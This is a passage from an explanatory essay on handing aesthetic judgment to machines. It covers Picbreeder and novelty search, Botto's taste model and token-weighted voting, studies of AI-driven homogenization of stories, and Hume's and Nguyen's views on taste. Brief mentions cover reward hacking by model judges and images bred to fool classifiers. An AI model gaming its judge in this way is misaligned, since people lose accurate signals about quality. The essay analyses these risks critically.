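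The formula could guide a search when the problem was easy. When Woolley and Stanley gave the search the right network for the Simple picture, so it only had to adjust the connection strengths, 19 of 20 runs succeeded.

They blame the failures on the intermediate steps. The original Eye looked nothing like an eye for about its first seven generations. The user who bred it kept those pictures because they were appealing, but a formula that rewards resemblance would discard them, and a better measure of resemblance would do so more reliably.

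They also argue that pursuing a target produces clumsy networks, because the program patches one part of the picture at a time. This is less certain, because the final networks they show, from ten runs per target, all have between 15 and 34 connections, whether the original had 5 or 75. That range may reflect how NEAT grew networks under these settings more than it reflects any target. It could also help explain why runs failed on the Butterfly and the Skull, since none of the networks shown for them had much more than half as many connections as the original. It can't explain why every run failed on the Warp, which needed only 12 connections.

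Comparing 74 generations with 30,000 also makes Picbreeder look more efficient than it was. Its users went through more than 140,000 generations in total, or about 2.1 million pictures. Nobody had asked for a skull, and Woolley and Stanley chose it as a target only after it turned up. But each automated run examined 4.5 million pictures, so the failure is still striking. They accept that NEAT found the Skull only once, but think an algorithm like this deserves credit for regularly producing interesting pictures, even if it can't produce a particular one on demand.

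### Novelty search

Stanley and his colleague Joel Lehman had already drawn a broader conclusion, that for ambitious goals it can be better not to aim at the goal. They tested this with an algorithm called novelty search, which rewards a candidate for being different from earlier ones. Its novelty is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours among the candidates found so far:

novelty(x) = (1/k) Σ distance(x, neighbour i)

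In their best-known test, simulated robots had to get through a maze, and the distance between two robots was measured from where they ended up. If a robot's three nearest neighbours stopped 2, 3 and 4 metres away, its novelty would be the average, 3. An algorithm that rewarded closeness to the exit kept sending robots into dead ends near it, while novelty search had no reason to keep revisiting them. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Lehman and Stanley report that novelty search solved the harder maze in 39 of 40 runs, compared with 3 of 40 for the algorithm that rewarded closeness.

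The result depends on the maze's outer wall. When Lehman and Stanley opened it, robots could score as novel by wandering ever further outside, and novelty search rarely found the exit. People also still guided the search by defining novelty as a difference in robots' final positions and by stopping when a robot reached the exit.

Another objection is that the trouble may come from having only one fixed goal, not from having goals at all. In *Innovation Engines* (2015), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune bred pictures from the same kind of network towards 1,000 goals at once. An image classifier, software that names the object in a picture, scored every picture on 1,000 kinds of object, and the program kept the best example of each. A picture bred as one object could take over as the best example of another, much as Stanley's alien became a car. This worked better than breeding towards one object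 at a time.

Some clients need a particular thing. A theatre that has sold tickets for *The Cherry Orchard* can't use a picture of a race car, however wonderful. Woolley and Stanley themselves say the damage may not matter to someone who only wants an immediate solution to a simple problem. Their argument applies better to early design, when the manager is still looking for a direction, than to fixing the date on the final poster.

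### Asking a language model what is interesting

Searching for novelty alone is a poor way to find good pictures. Two images of random static differ at almost every pixel, so a program that measured novelty pixel by pixel could keep finding new images forever without making one worth looking at. On Picbreeder, people judged which images were worth looking at and ignored the static. More recently, researchers including Lehman, Stanley and Jeff Clune have used language models to make that judgment.

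*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman, Stanley and Clune, 2023) did this for AI agents learning tasks in simulated worlds, including a simple game resembling Minecraft. A common method is to train an agent on whatever tasks it is currently improving at, but the agent can then keep practicing endless trivial variants, such as collecting two pieces of wood and then three. OMNI gives a language model a list of tasks the agent already does well and has it pick which other tasks would be interesting to learn next. Agents trained this way did better on the interesting tasks than agents trained only by rate of improvement. The researchers had decided which tasks were interesting, so the result shows that the language model's choices matched theirs in a case where most people would agree. Its successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), has a model write new tasks as computer code, and another step checks whether each differs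 from earlier ones in an interesting way.

*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (Bradley, Dai and colleagues, 2023) applied a related idea to creative writing. To produce a varied set of short stories, for example, the program sets up a grid with one axis running from horror to romance and the other from a tragic ending to a happy one. A language model rewrites an existing story, and a model judges where the new version belongs on the grid and how good it is. The new version replaces the story already in that square if it is better. After many rounds, the grid holds the best tragic romance found, the best happy horror story, and so on. This protects variety better than keeping one overall winner, but only along the axes somebody named, so every story could still have the same narrator.

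These methods again rely on a judge whose taste someone has to check, and that judge has more influence than one that grades finished work, because it decides which drafts get descendants. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune bred pictures that looked to people like abstract patterns or static, but that a classifier was almost certain showed familiar objects. They made some of them with the kind of network Picbreeder uses. A model that judges interestingness could have similar blind spots, and Heilig's tests with literary nonsense suggest where to look for them. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* lists reward hacking among its method's limitations.

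### Botto's weekly cycle

The German artist Mario Klingemann designed Botto to find out, as Fortune (2025) puts it, whether a machine can be an artist. It issued its first work in October 2021. A group called BottoDAO governs it, and members vote in proportion to how much of the cryptocurrency $BOTTO they hold. Botto's documentation describes a weekly cycle:

1. A program combines random words and phrases into prompts, usually adding a theme that the members have chosen. Image generators turn the prompts into as many as 70,000 images.
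2. A "taste model", trained on past votes, picks 350 of them.
3. The 350 join about 700 survivors from earlier weeks. Voters see two images at a time and choose one, and in the last 24 hours they can put extra points on their favourites.
4. The image with the most voting points goes to auction, and the 349 with the fewest leave the pool.
5. The votes train the taste model, and also change which features of the prompts the program reuses.

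Nobody gives Botto a definition of good art, and its rules forbid people from writing the prompts or retouching the images. Every 13th week, the software chooses the work itself instead of putting it to a vote.

### Who sees the rejected images

Botto's voters see at most 350 of each week's 70,000 new images, or 0.5%. By January 2025, the taste model had kept more than 4 million images from voters. *Who Chooses the Artwork?* (2026), a study of Botto, describes the resulting division of power as "distributed but asymmetrical".

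The preselection is easy to miss. Botto's *Project Summary* states that it "creates 350 art pieces a week", and The Washington Times (2026) also gave 350 as the number it generates. Anyone who read only those descriptions would think that the voters see everything Botto generates. This is hidden delegation, because the voters make the final choice after a model has already made 99.5% of the rejections.

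The taste model learns from votes on images that it has already selected. If it wrongly gives pale landscapes low scores, voters will see few of them and have little chance to correct the error. Botto reduces this risk by including some images with unfamiliar features, but the software selects those too. A stricter check would be to add 35 random rejects to the pool each week without labelling them. If they did as well with voters as the taste model's picks, the preselection would be adding nothing. Since January 2025, Botto has also used random images from the millions that voters haven't seen as starting points for new ones, so voters may see altered versions of some rejects.

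Right Click Save, an online magazine about digital art, analysed the first 52 works that Botto sold and found that the range of colours narrowed and human figures became less common. This could reflect the voters' taste, the taste model's estimate of it, or the prompts. The sold works alone aren't enough to tell which, but a random sample of unseen images from the same year could help.

### How holdings affect the vote

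Anyone who logs in to Botto gets 100 voting points a week. Members get one more for each token they stake, or lock up, for the whole week, according to Botto's *Voting Points (VP)*. Voters use these points to choose which image goes to auction and, since December 2022, which images leave the pool.

Botto weights votes differently when training its taste model than when choosing a work to auction. Its documentation gives a training example in which 500 votes from separate people count for more than 2,000 votes from one person. Suppose one large holder puts 2,000 points on a picture of a skull, and 500 people put one point each on a garden. The skull goes to auction, while the taste model learns more from the garden. This limits a rich voter's influence on the model, but the works Botto is known for may not match the taste the model is learning.

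In May 2026, *BIP-95* (MannyBotto, 2026) proposed stopping any one account from giving a single work more than 100,000 points a week, which is still as many as 1,000 people have with their free points. Its stated reason was that a large enough holder can "effectively decide the weekly mint" (the choice of work to sell) whatever everyone else prefers. Members rejected the cap, with 62.2% of the tokens against it. This vote also counted tokens, so the people the cap would have restrained had the most power to block it.

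A later proposal on Botto's forum acknowledges that people can buy governance power instead of earning it, and that some large holders still override smaller ones, though many choose not to. It suggests letting holders lend their points to groups such as art schools. That would bring in more judges, but the holders would choose which groups got the points.

### What the market does to the goal

Botto doesn't use sale prices to train its models, but prices can still influence the training through the voters, because those who stake tokens share 40% of the proceeds. In the original design, the project used auction proceeds to buy and destroy $BOTTO tokens, which made the remaining ones more valuable. Klingemann, Hudson and Epstein (2022) write in *Botto* that this encouraged people to vote for images that would sell for high prices.

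A Botto voter may therefore love a difficult image but choose the one that collectors are likely to buy. The taste model treats that choice as an aesthetic preference, just as a model trained on Reddit votes treats an upvote meant as encouragement the same as one for a good story. Comparing token holders' choices with those of people who vote only with free points, and who get no share of the proceeds, could help estimate the size of the effect. If the choices differ systematically, money is one likely reason, though the two groups may also differ in taste.

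The market for Botto's work has weakened since the early sales. Its first 42 works sold for 7 to 100 ETH each (ETH is the currency of the Ethereum blockchain) and averaged about 18. In March 2026, members approved a minimum price of 1 ETH, with 51.2% of the tokens in favour. The proposal, MannyBotto's *BIP-93*, is meant to protect the "perceived value" of the works in a slow market, and keeps unsold ones in the project's treasury. Total sales had passed $6 million by then, according to The Washington Times, including about $2.5 million from the first 42 works.

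### Botto in 2026

Botto's members have been handing more of the choices to its software. In 2025, they stopped voting on the description that accompanies each sold work and let the software pick it, as MannyBotto proposed in *BIP-76*. On the day they rejected the cap on voting points, they unanimously approved a trial in which Botto also names its own weekly winner. Under MannyBotto's *BIP-96*, the software picks from the voters' top 20 and publishes its reasons, while the voters' winner still goes to auction during the 13-week trial. This is a sensible way to test a model judge before relying on it, because members can compare its choice with theirs every week. But the software chooses using the taste model, which has already decided which new images reach the voters, so the trial can't reveal which images that model wrongly rejected.

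Botto has also worked partly from a written goal since July 2025, when it added a second process that its documentation calls *Creative Reasoning*. In this process, language models set a direction for each session, make an image, criticise it and revise the prompt. The criteria include composition, emotion, "populist appeal", "meme potential" and "AI slop detection". The process makes only a few hundred images a week but started with a sixth of the places in the voting pool. If it makes 300 images and gets 58 of the 350 new places, each image has about a 19% chance of reaching the voters, compared with 0.4% for an image from the original process. Whoever wrote the criteria therefore has considerable influence over what the voters see.

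### Many small choices or one vote

A Picbreeder user sees every picture they reject and can go back a generation if they change their mind. Other people who dislike the result can branch from an earlier picture. A bad choice affects only one line of descent. In Botto, an error in what the taste model has learned affects the next week's shortlist for everyone, and no voter can go back and choose from the 69,650 images left off the shortlist.

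The two systems also handle disagreement differently. On Picbreeder, one user can breed a skull while another breeds a butterfly. Botto's members have to choose one work a week, and a holder with enough tokens can decide the vote alone. Botto's members can, however, debate and change the rules, while nobody on Picbreeder decides what the collection should become. In practice the members have limited control over the software, because Klingemann is the only person who works on the AI code. INCA, in a critical brief posted on Botto's forum, calls the arrangement a "cyborg monarchy" and the voting unpaid labour. The charge of unpaid labour fits people who vote with free points better than it fits token holders, who share in the sales.

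Picbreeder's method takes far more of people's time per finished work than Botto's. If the theatre manager bred eight posters this way, with 20 rounds of 15 drafts each, she would look at 2,400 drafts. That might be worth it for the posters, but not for every social media image. For those, she could use a taste model to make the shortlist, as Botto does, and regularly check a random sample of the images it rejected.

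## Writers and designers who keep the final say

A writer who asks a chatbot for a plot, or a designer who asks one for a layout, has more control than Botto's voters, who never see most of the images its software makes. Writers and designers can stop bad work because nothing is released until they approve it. But their approval does much less to prevent homogenization, the growing similarity of works across many users, which can happen even when every work is good.

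### Better stories that are more alike

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Of these, 95 wrote alone, 100 could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and 98 could ask for up to five. The writers chose whether to use the ideas and wrote the stories themselves. Another 600 people then rated six stories each.

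| Access to AI ideas | Rated novelty | Rated usefulness | Similarity to the group's other stories (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | baseline | baseline | 90.0 |
| One idea | +5.4% | +3.7% | 90.8 |
| Up to five ideas | +8.1% | +9.0% | 90.7 |

"Usefulness" here means how well a story suits its readers and how likely it is to become a published book. Most of the gains went to writers who had scored low on a word test of creativity.

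Doshi and Hauser measured similarity with a model that turns each story into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compared each story with the average of the others in its group. Similarity rose by less than one point out of 100. They also express the rise as 10.7% and 8.9% of the 8.1-point range among the human-only stories. Some later accounts report that similarity itself rose by 10.7%, which overstates the effect about tenfold.

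The writers were poor judges of how the AI had affected their stories. Those with access to AI ideas rated their own stories no more novel or useful than the other writers rated theirs, although readers saw a difference. They had even less chance of noticing a resemblance to strangers' stories, because they never read them.

### What approval cannot show

Suppose 100 theatres each ask the same design system for a poster, and each manager approves a good one. Seventy of the posters share one layout, a large face above a band of text. Every manager was right to approve, because each poster does its job. But the approval rate is 100%, the same as it would be if all the layouts were different. Reviewing each poster more carefully wouldn't reveal the problem, because the repetition is visible only when the posters are compared.

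Someone who sees several posters will quickly notice the common layout. If 70 of 100 posters share it and the other 30 all differ, two picked at random have the same layout 49% of the time (70 × 69 / (100 × 99)). Five picked at random include at least two with the common layout 97% of the time. But a manager has little reason to collect other theatres' posters, and might keep the popular layout anyway if it sells tickets. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer gains from using AI but together they produce a narrower range of stories.

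### How similar AI models' answers are

If different AI models had different habits, the theatres could avoid the shared layout by using different models. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) looked for such differences in text in *Artificial Hivemind*. They built a dataset, Infinity-Chat, of 26,070 real chatbot requests that had many possible good answers. They then had more than 70 models generate 50 answers to each of 100 requests from the dataset. The main paper covers 25 of those models.

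When one model answered the same request several times, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8, out of a maximum of 1, in 79% of cases. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, used some of the same phrases to advertise an iPhone case. Two models gave an identical motto for a self-help page, but both were Qwen models, so that match is little evidence of similarity between models from separate companies.

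These figures are hard to interpret without a comparison. Jiang and colleagues report that answers to unrelated requests had a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2, which they describe as only a guide to the scale. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) makes a stricter comparison by using answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same question, but not all of it, since Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often.

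Schaeffer and colleagues also questioned the original paper's best-known example, in which metaphors about time seemed to fall into two groups, rivers and weavers. They found one dominant idea and many rare ones, with rivers in 90% of the 2,150 original answers they examined and weaving in only 3%. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

Neither paper shows whether people would give more varied answers, and people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect human answers but suspected that language models wrote most of the submissions.

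In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026) compared creative hypotheses from people and GPT-5.4 about odd events, such as stars disappearing one by one from the night sky. Three people sorted batches of 20 answers into distinct ideas, without knowing who or what had written them. Answers from 20 people contained 7.5 distinct ideas on average, while 20 answers from GPT-5.4 contained 1.8. The comparison covers only two questions and one model, but the gap is large and doesn't depend on embeddings.

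### Scoring answers that people disagree about

Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgments, from 25 people per item, and compared them with scores from language models, reward models and model judges. The models' scores matched the average human rating less closely when people disagreed about an answer or when the answers were about equally good.

Some of this drop would happen with any judge. If the answers have similar average ratings, there is little difference to predict, and an average is less certain when the individual ratings are far apart. The drop still matters because if people like two answers equally but a reward model scores one higher, training will favour that answer and make the other rarer. Jiang and colleagues point out this risk but leave the causes of the similarity between models to future research.

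### Later experiments

Other studies have found the same pattern as Doshi and Hauser. For example, *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites research by Moon, Green and Kushlev in which essays by people added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as essays by GPT-4 did.

The main contrary result comes from *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (Wan and Kalman, 2025). Wan and Kalman suspected that Doshi and Hauser's writers converged because everyone got ideas from the same prompt, so they had GPT-4o write 300 plots as ten invented characters with different backgrounds and interests, and gave writers random plots from this set. The AI ideas did not make the stories more alike. Average similarity was 90.6 for people writing alone, 90.1 with one plot and 90.2 with up to five.

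With only 97 stories, the experiment was too small to show that the plots increased variety. But a rise in similarity as large as Doshi and Hauser's is unlikely, since they found 0.87 points for the effect of one plot and the 95% range here runs from about −1.4 to 0.4. Wan and Kalman didn't give a third set of writers plots from the original prompt, so their result could also come from using a newer model or different participants.

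Nguyen and colleagues ran a much larger study, with 450 people writing hypotheses and 1,800 writing short stories. They varied whether a person or an AI model came up with the ideas, wrote the draft and finished it. When one model wrote a draft and a person edited it, the results varied less than what people wrote alone. When the model only suggested ideas and a person did the writing, variety was slightly lower for stories and higher for hypotheses.

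The effect also depends on how many people use the AI. If a fraction x of people use it, the average difference between two works is

D = (1 − x)²H + x²A + 2x(1 − x)M,

where H is the average difference between two works made without AI, A is the difference between two made with it, and M is the difference between one of each. Suppose H and M are both 1 and A is 0.33, which is about what Nguyen and colleagues measured for people who simply copy GPT-5.4's answers. D is then 0.83 if half the people copy, 0.46 if nine in ten do, and 0.33 if everyone does. The loss starts slowly because a copied answer still differs from the ones people wrote themselves, so early users may see little sign of a problem.

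When Nguyen and colleagues let people choose whether to accept finished answers, half accepted. Variety fell to 84% of the human-only level, close to what the formula predicts, and rated quality rose by 24%.

The studies disagree about whether AI ideas are harmful when a person does all the writing. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), a preregistered study of metaphors, found that the loss of variety was concentrated at the idea stage. Doshi and Hauser's results fit that, but Nguyen and colleagues' mostly don't. The results may differ because Nguyen and colleagues' AI ideas were phrases of three to five words, which leave more for the writer to invent than Doshi and Hauser's three-sentence plots. Nobody has tested this by varying the length of the idea in one experiment.

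### Who sets the direction

People can keep other jobs besides approving the finished work. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared several in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* For each story, a different person or AI agent did each job: planning, writing, reviewing, revising, and then a second review and revision. Readers rated all-AI stories 5.10 out of 7 for creativity and all-human stories 4.35. But the human stories differed much more from one another, scoring 0.53 on a measure where 0 means no difference, compared with 0.19 for the AI stories. The AI agents all ran on GPT-4 Turbo, an old model, so the results may be different with newer ones.

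Li and colleagues then put people in one role in otherwise all-AI chains. A human planner increased variety without lowering creativity ratings, and the extra variety remained after the AI writing and revision that followed. Human revisers also increased variety, but creativity ratings fell. Human reviewers added much less variety than planners or revisers.

This weakens the case for approval as a form of oversight. Reviewers in this experiment had to write at least 100 words, twice per story, about its strengths, its weaknesses and how to make it more creative. Someone who only clicks "approve" gives the system far less information.

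When people can use AI however they like, most ask it for a full draft. In two experiments, Jo and Raghavan (2026, *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*) had 200 people write short stories and 400 write a pitch for a camera. Half of each group had an AI assistant, which they had to use at least once. Of those with the assistant, 91% of the story writers and 83% of the pitch writers requested at least one complete draft. The drafts were very similar, and many of the stories began with "I woke up".

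Most people edited the AI's draft or asked for changes. Their final versions were much more varied than the drafts, though still less varied than what people wrote alone. Participants who could win a bonus for originality kept less of the AI's text than those who could win one for technical quality, and their camera pitches were more varied. Their stories were also more varied, but that difference was not statistically significant. People with more experience of AI relied more heavily on its suggestions, so practice alone may not solve the problem.

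The theatre could apply this by telling its designer that a poster has to be good and also stand out from other theatres' posters. If Jo and Raghavan's results carry over, that would probably help somewhat but modestly reduce technical quality.

### What creatives hand over

Before building their benchmark, Hopkins and colleagues surveyed 50 creatives on the Contra network in November 2025 about how they used AI:

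| Share of the creative process that AI supports | Respondents |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 1 to 25% | 27 |
| 25 to 50% | 16 |
| 50 to 75% | 4 |
| 75 to 100% | 2 |

They tended to use AI first to explore ideas, then to make prototypes and finally to refine work for clients. They wanted to keep control of the project. One asked for a tool that would help bring their ideas to life but "not take the wheel entirely". Two thirds said their earnings had risen with AI use, and 80% thought AI would enhance creativity.

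These answers come only from freelancers, and the percentage of a process that uses AI doesn't show who made the important decisions. A designer could use AI for 10% of a project and get the whole concept from it. People who explore ideas with AI may also be giving it some of the planning. In Li and colleagues' experiment, a person's involvement at the planning stage added variety without lowering creativity.

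Students report a similar division of labour. *SuperSkillsStack* (Huang and Poon, 2026) analysed reflections by 80 student design teams, who mostly used AI for early work such as brainstorming and organising information. Every team described using its own taste to evaluate or refine what the AI produced. But the assignment asked them where AI had failed and how they had responded, so they had good reason to mention their own judgment.

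### Whether people's intentions change

A person can keep the final say and still end up wanting what the tool offers. Suppose the theatre manager asks for something melancholy but funny, gets a handsome poster that is only melancholy, and decides this is what she had in mind. Her approval would look like evidence that the system had understood the brief, even though it had missed the humour.

Doshi and Hauser come closest to measuring whether writers abandon their own plans after seeing AI ideas. Stories by writers with access to AI ideas were about 5% more similar to an AI idea than stories by people who wrote alone. This shows that the ideas influenced the stories, but not that the writers abandoned an earlier plan, because the researchers didn't ask them what they had intended to write.

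A proper test would record the writer's plan before any suggestions appear, then ask about it again afterwards. The sequence in Jo and Raghavan's story experiment would suit such a test, because participants spent up to five minutes outlining before they could use the AI. For a simpler check, the manager can keep her original brief and ask a colleague whether the approved poster fits it.

### Offering more than one option

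Showing people several options helps only if the options really differ. In Doshi and Hauser's study, writers who could ask for up to five ideas asked for 2.55 on average, but their stories were almost as alike as those of writers who could ask for only one. The ideas all came from the same model. When Wan and Kalman ran the study's prompt 30 times, the plots had an average similarity of 91.0, compared with 82.9 for plots by different invented characters.

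Different users also need different options. If the design system offers every theatre the same four layouts and all four are equally popular, each manager will have a real choice, but two posters picked at random from the 100 will still share a layout 24% of the time.

Nguyen and colleagues tried to vary the answers each user gets by using several models and having them imitate invented characters. In the sorting test, 20 answers from such a mixture contained 7.2 distinct ideas, nearly as many as the 7.5 in people's answers. A separate analysis suggests that the characters and the extra models both helped. For people who copy the AI's answers, adding characters to a single model raised the variety of hypotheses by 24% of the human-only level, and adding four more models raised it by another 20%. The mixture made much less difference when the AI only suggested ideas, because there was less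 variety to recover.

### Changing the sampling or the prompt

Another approach is to change how a model picks each word. Min-p sampling, for example, rules out words much less likely than the model's top choice, which allows more randomness among the rest without producing gibberish. Jiang and colleagues found that it reduced the most extreme repetition, but 81% of pairs of answers still had a similarity above 0.7.

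Min-p may be a poor test case, so this doesn't show that sampling can never help. Schaeffer and colleagues point to a reanalysis of human ratings collected by min-p's own developers, which found that min-p had no advantage over ordinary sampling in quality or diversity. So far there is little evidence that min-p restores variety.

Schaeffer and colleagues also tried asking for originality by rewording a request for a metaphor in five ways, such as telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. They tested these prompts on 12 topics and 15 models. The embeddings became much more varied, and the most common idea became somewhat less dominant. But with the poet prompt, the effective number of ideas, which gives less weight to rare ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant. More answers were also too hard to classify. A manager who adds "be original"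 to her brief may get more varied wording or decoration without getting more concepts.

### Checking the whole set

The sorting test that Nguyen and colleagues used can also serve as an audit. Someone takes a random sample of finished works, hides where they came from, and asks a few people to group those that share an idea. The three people in the study often grouped the works differently, but they largely agreed on which batches were more varied (their group counts had an average correlation of 0.81).

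Software could do the first pass. Across the ten batches, an embedding measure ranked variety almost as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.92. Counting distinct word pairs did much worse, at 0.39, because a model can express one idea in many different words. Embeddings have a weaker version of the same problem. Li and colleagues warn that paraphrasing can raise their diversity score, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that the similarity of two answers only modestly predicts whether they share an idea. An embedding score is therefore better for choosing which sets people should inspect than for deciding whether two works are too alike. These tests all used text, so a measure for posters would need its own check against human sorting.

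The theatre manager can check her season's eight posters for repetition by laying them side by side and asking someone who didn't approve them to sort them. She can't do this for the other 99 theatres because only the company running the design system can see all their posters together. The company would also have to decide how much repetition is too much. A theatre may want its own posters to look related, but it probably doesn't want them to look like other theatres' posters.

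## Arguments over whether taste can be delegated and should match ours

In every case so far, one judge's verdict has stood in for another's. A reward model stands in for the people who rated its training pictures, and the critic in the web design loop stood in for one engineer. Some philosophers doubt that anyone can adopt another's verdict of taste. Others ask whether a machine that chooses for people should share their taste.

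Suppose the owner of a small hotel needs thirty pictures for the lobby and corridors, and also wonders which novel is her favourite. An AI system could pick the pictures and name a novel, but she has much better reasons to accept its choice of pictures than its choice of novel.

### Hume's true judges

In his 1757 essay *Of the Standard of Taste*, the Scottish philosopher David Hume starts by observing that people disagree about art even more than they seem to. Everyone praises elegance and simplicity in writing, but critics stop agreeing once they discuss particular works, because they mean different things by those words. The designers who cited clean layout to defend opposite screens had the same problem.

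Hume agrees that beauty is not a quality in objects, but he denies that all tastes are equal. The opposing view is that a feeling refers to nothing outside itself, so a thousand people could feel differently about one poem without any of them being mistaken. Hume replies that nobody believes tastes are equal when two works are far apart in quality, and that ranking the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton is like thinking a molehill as high as Tenerife. He is just as sure that nobody could consider John Bunyan the equal of the essayist Joseph Addison. Many critics would now put Bunyan first, so even a confident consensus may last only a few generations.

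Hume's solution is to specify the judge instead of the work. He retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a cask. One calls it good apart from a hint of leather, and the other detects iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds a key on a leather strap. The men's palates would have been just as fine without the key, but the bystanders would have been harder to convince. Hume thinks general rules of art are like the key, because a good critic can use them to show a bad one what he missed.

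Hume defines the standard of taste as the joint verdict of true judges, who have good sense, sensitivity to small differences, practice, experience in comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. He admits that such judges are rare and hard to identify, but insists that whether someone has these qualities is a question of fact. People can therefore look for evidence of them, in a machine as well as in a person.

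Of Hume's requirements for a good judge, practice and comparison seem the easiest for an AI to meet, since a large model has been trained on more pictures and novels than anyone could see or read in a lifetime. But Hume also wanted a judge to return to the same work, because showy beauty pleases at first and then grows dull. A reward model that gives a picture a 9 today will still give it a 9 on the hundredth viewing, when a hotel receptionist who sees it every day may feel differently about it.

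AI models have a mixed record on prejudice. In Haverals and Martin's experiment, labels naming the author swayed AI models far more than people, but a developer can remove a label, while a human critic can't be made to forget a name. A learned preference for attractive faces is harder to remove from a model. Hume also counts it as prejudice to judge a work from one's own position instead of its intended audience's. A score calculated without reference to the brief, like LAION's, can't avoid this fault.

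Good sense includes asking what a work is for and whether it succeeds, and the best general models did well when Hu and colleagues asked them whether pictures suited an occasion. They do worse on delicacy, which AUV-Bench tests with planted faults that are like the key in the cask. Even the best model fully identified only a minority of the faults.

Hume's phrase is "delicate sentiment", and a machine may have no sentiments. Chemists could detect iron in the wine without tasting it, but somebody would have to tell them that iron spoils wine. Similarly, a model without feelings might become very good at detecting what people respond to, but depend on people to learn whether the response was pleasure. *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) compares how people and GPT, Claude and Gemini evaluate images, and covers feelings as well as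 verdicts. ("Interoception" is the sense of one's own body from the inside.) The researchers could not make the procedure fully the same for people and models, which is hard to avoid when only the people have bodies.

Hume thinks even perfect judges would sometimes disagree, blamelessly, because of their temperaments or the customs of their age and country. Someone may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and no standard can decide between these preferences. Hopkins and colleagues' benchmark makes a similar distinction between convergence and divergence, but Hume draws the line by asking whether a defect in one of the judges explains the disagreement. On his view, an outvoted judge may be right, and even a unanimous panel may share a prejudice.

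### Judging a work at second hand

Hume assumes that a bad critic can learn from a good one. In 1980, the philosopher Richard Wollheim proposed a limit on this, which he called the acquaintance principle. As Robert Hopkins quotes it, judgments of aesthetic value "must be based on first-hand experience of their objects", and people can pass them on only within very narrow limits. Nanay's *Acquaintance Principle, imagination, and mental imagery* illustrates the idea with a neighbour's new car. We can take her word that the car is red, but under the principle we must see it ourselves before judging it beautiful.

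On this view, the hotel owner can't acquire the judgment that a picture is beautiful from an AI system, however reliable the system is. If the system has no experiences, it also has no aesthetic judgment of its own to pass on, and has at most a prediction of what people would judge.

TasteBench provides a practical argument for something like Wollheim's principle. The program that always picked the first item did very well until the researchers shuffled the order. Verdicts that don't depend on the work can be right for a long time and then fail without warning. But this is only a reason for the judge to examine the work, which a model can do whether or not it has experiences.

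Critics think the acquaintance principle is too strict. *On an apparent truism in aesthetics* (2003) asks whether a good description, or acquaintance with some substitute for the work, could be enough. Conceptual art is a common counterexample, since someone might appreciate the idea of exhibiting a urinal without seeing the urinal. Sauchelli's *In Defence of the Acquaintance Principle in Aesthetics* replies that a properly qualified version of the principle survives such cases.

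Lopes points out in *Aesthetic Acquaintance* that the traditional contrast between seeing a thing and hearing about it leaves out images. Most people who have an opinion about Angelina Jolie's looks got it from pictures of her. The hotel owner will probably also choose from small pictures on a screen, and she may find that a painting she liked as a thumbnail is overbearing at two metres wide. A strict version of the principle would therefore rule out her judgment as well as the machine's.

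Acting on a recommendation is widely accepted, and defenders of the principle allow for it in several ways. Hopkins suggests that the demand to judge for yourself doesn't apply until you have seen a work, because you can't meet it before then. Aaron Meskin holds that a recommendation is only evidence of how likely you are to judge the work good. Meskin's account suits a reward model well, because developers train it to predict people's judgments. The owner can hang a picture because it has a high score, as long as she doesn't tell guests how beautiful it is before she has looked at it.

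### Nguyen on doing your own looking

In *Autonomy and Aesthetic Engagement*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen thinks the debate about acquaintance has hidden a second demand. People should experience works for themselves and also reach their own conclusions about them. He calls this second demand the Autonomy Principle, and uses two invented characters to distinguish it from acquaintance.

Nguyen compares two people, Brandon and Kate. Brandon rents the audio tour at every museum and looks only at the paintings and details it mentions. He accepts its verdict on a painting once he can see the qualities for himself, which satisfies the acquaintance principle. Kate watches many films and thinks hard about them, but she breaks the principle by sometimes judging films she hasn't seen, based on the director's other work. Nguyen would trust many of Brandon's individual verdicts more than Kate's guesses,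 but thinks Kate has a much richer aesthetic life.

People reread books and argue about them as if there were a right answer, yet they don't defer to experts as they would to a doctor. One explanation is that aesthetic judgments only express personal responses. Nguyen instead thinks they can be correct or incorrect, and that appreciation works like a game. Players try to win, but most of them play for the sake of playing. In the same way, people try to judge a painting correctly, but what they value is the looking and interpreting. Taking an expert's verdict would skip that activity, just as looking up the answer to a puzzle skips the solving.

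In *Art as a Shelter from Science*, Nguyen adds that people set up these rules deliberately to protect a small area of life where they still examine particular things for themselves. Modern science is too large for anyone to check most of what they rely on, so the best they can manage is what he calls indirect autonomy, which means understanding why they trust a source without grasping all its evidence. A published reply agrees that appreciation is the purpose of the practice but denies that people need the reversed motives of a game to pursue it.

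The argument depends heavily on the reader sharing Nguyen's reaction to Brandon. Someone who thinks Brandon is having a lovely time at the museum will worry less about him. The argument also concerns people looking at art for its own sake, and much aesthetic judgment is made for other purposes.

### The lobby and the novel

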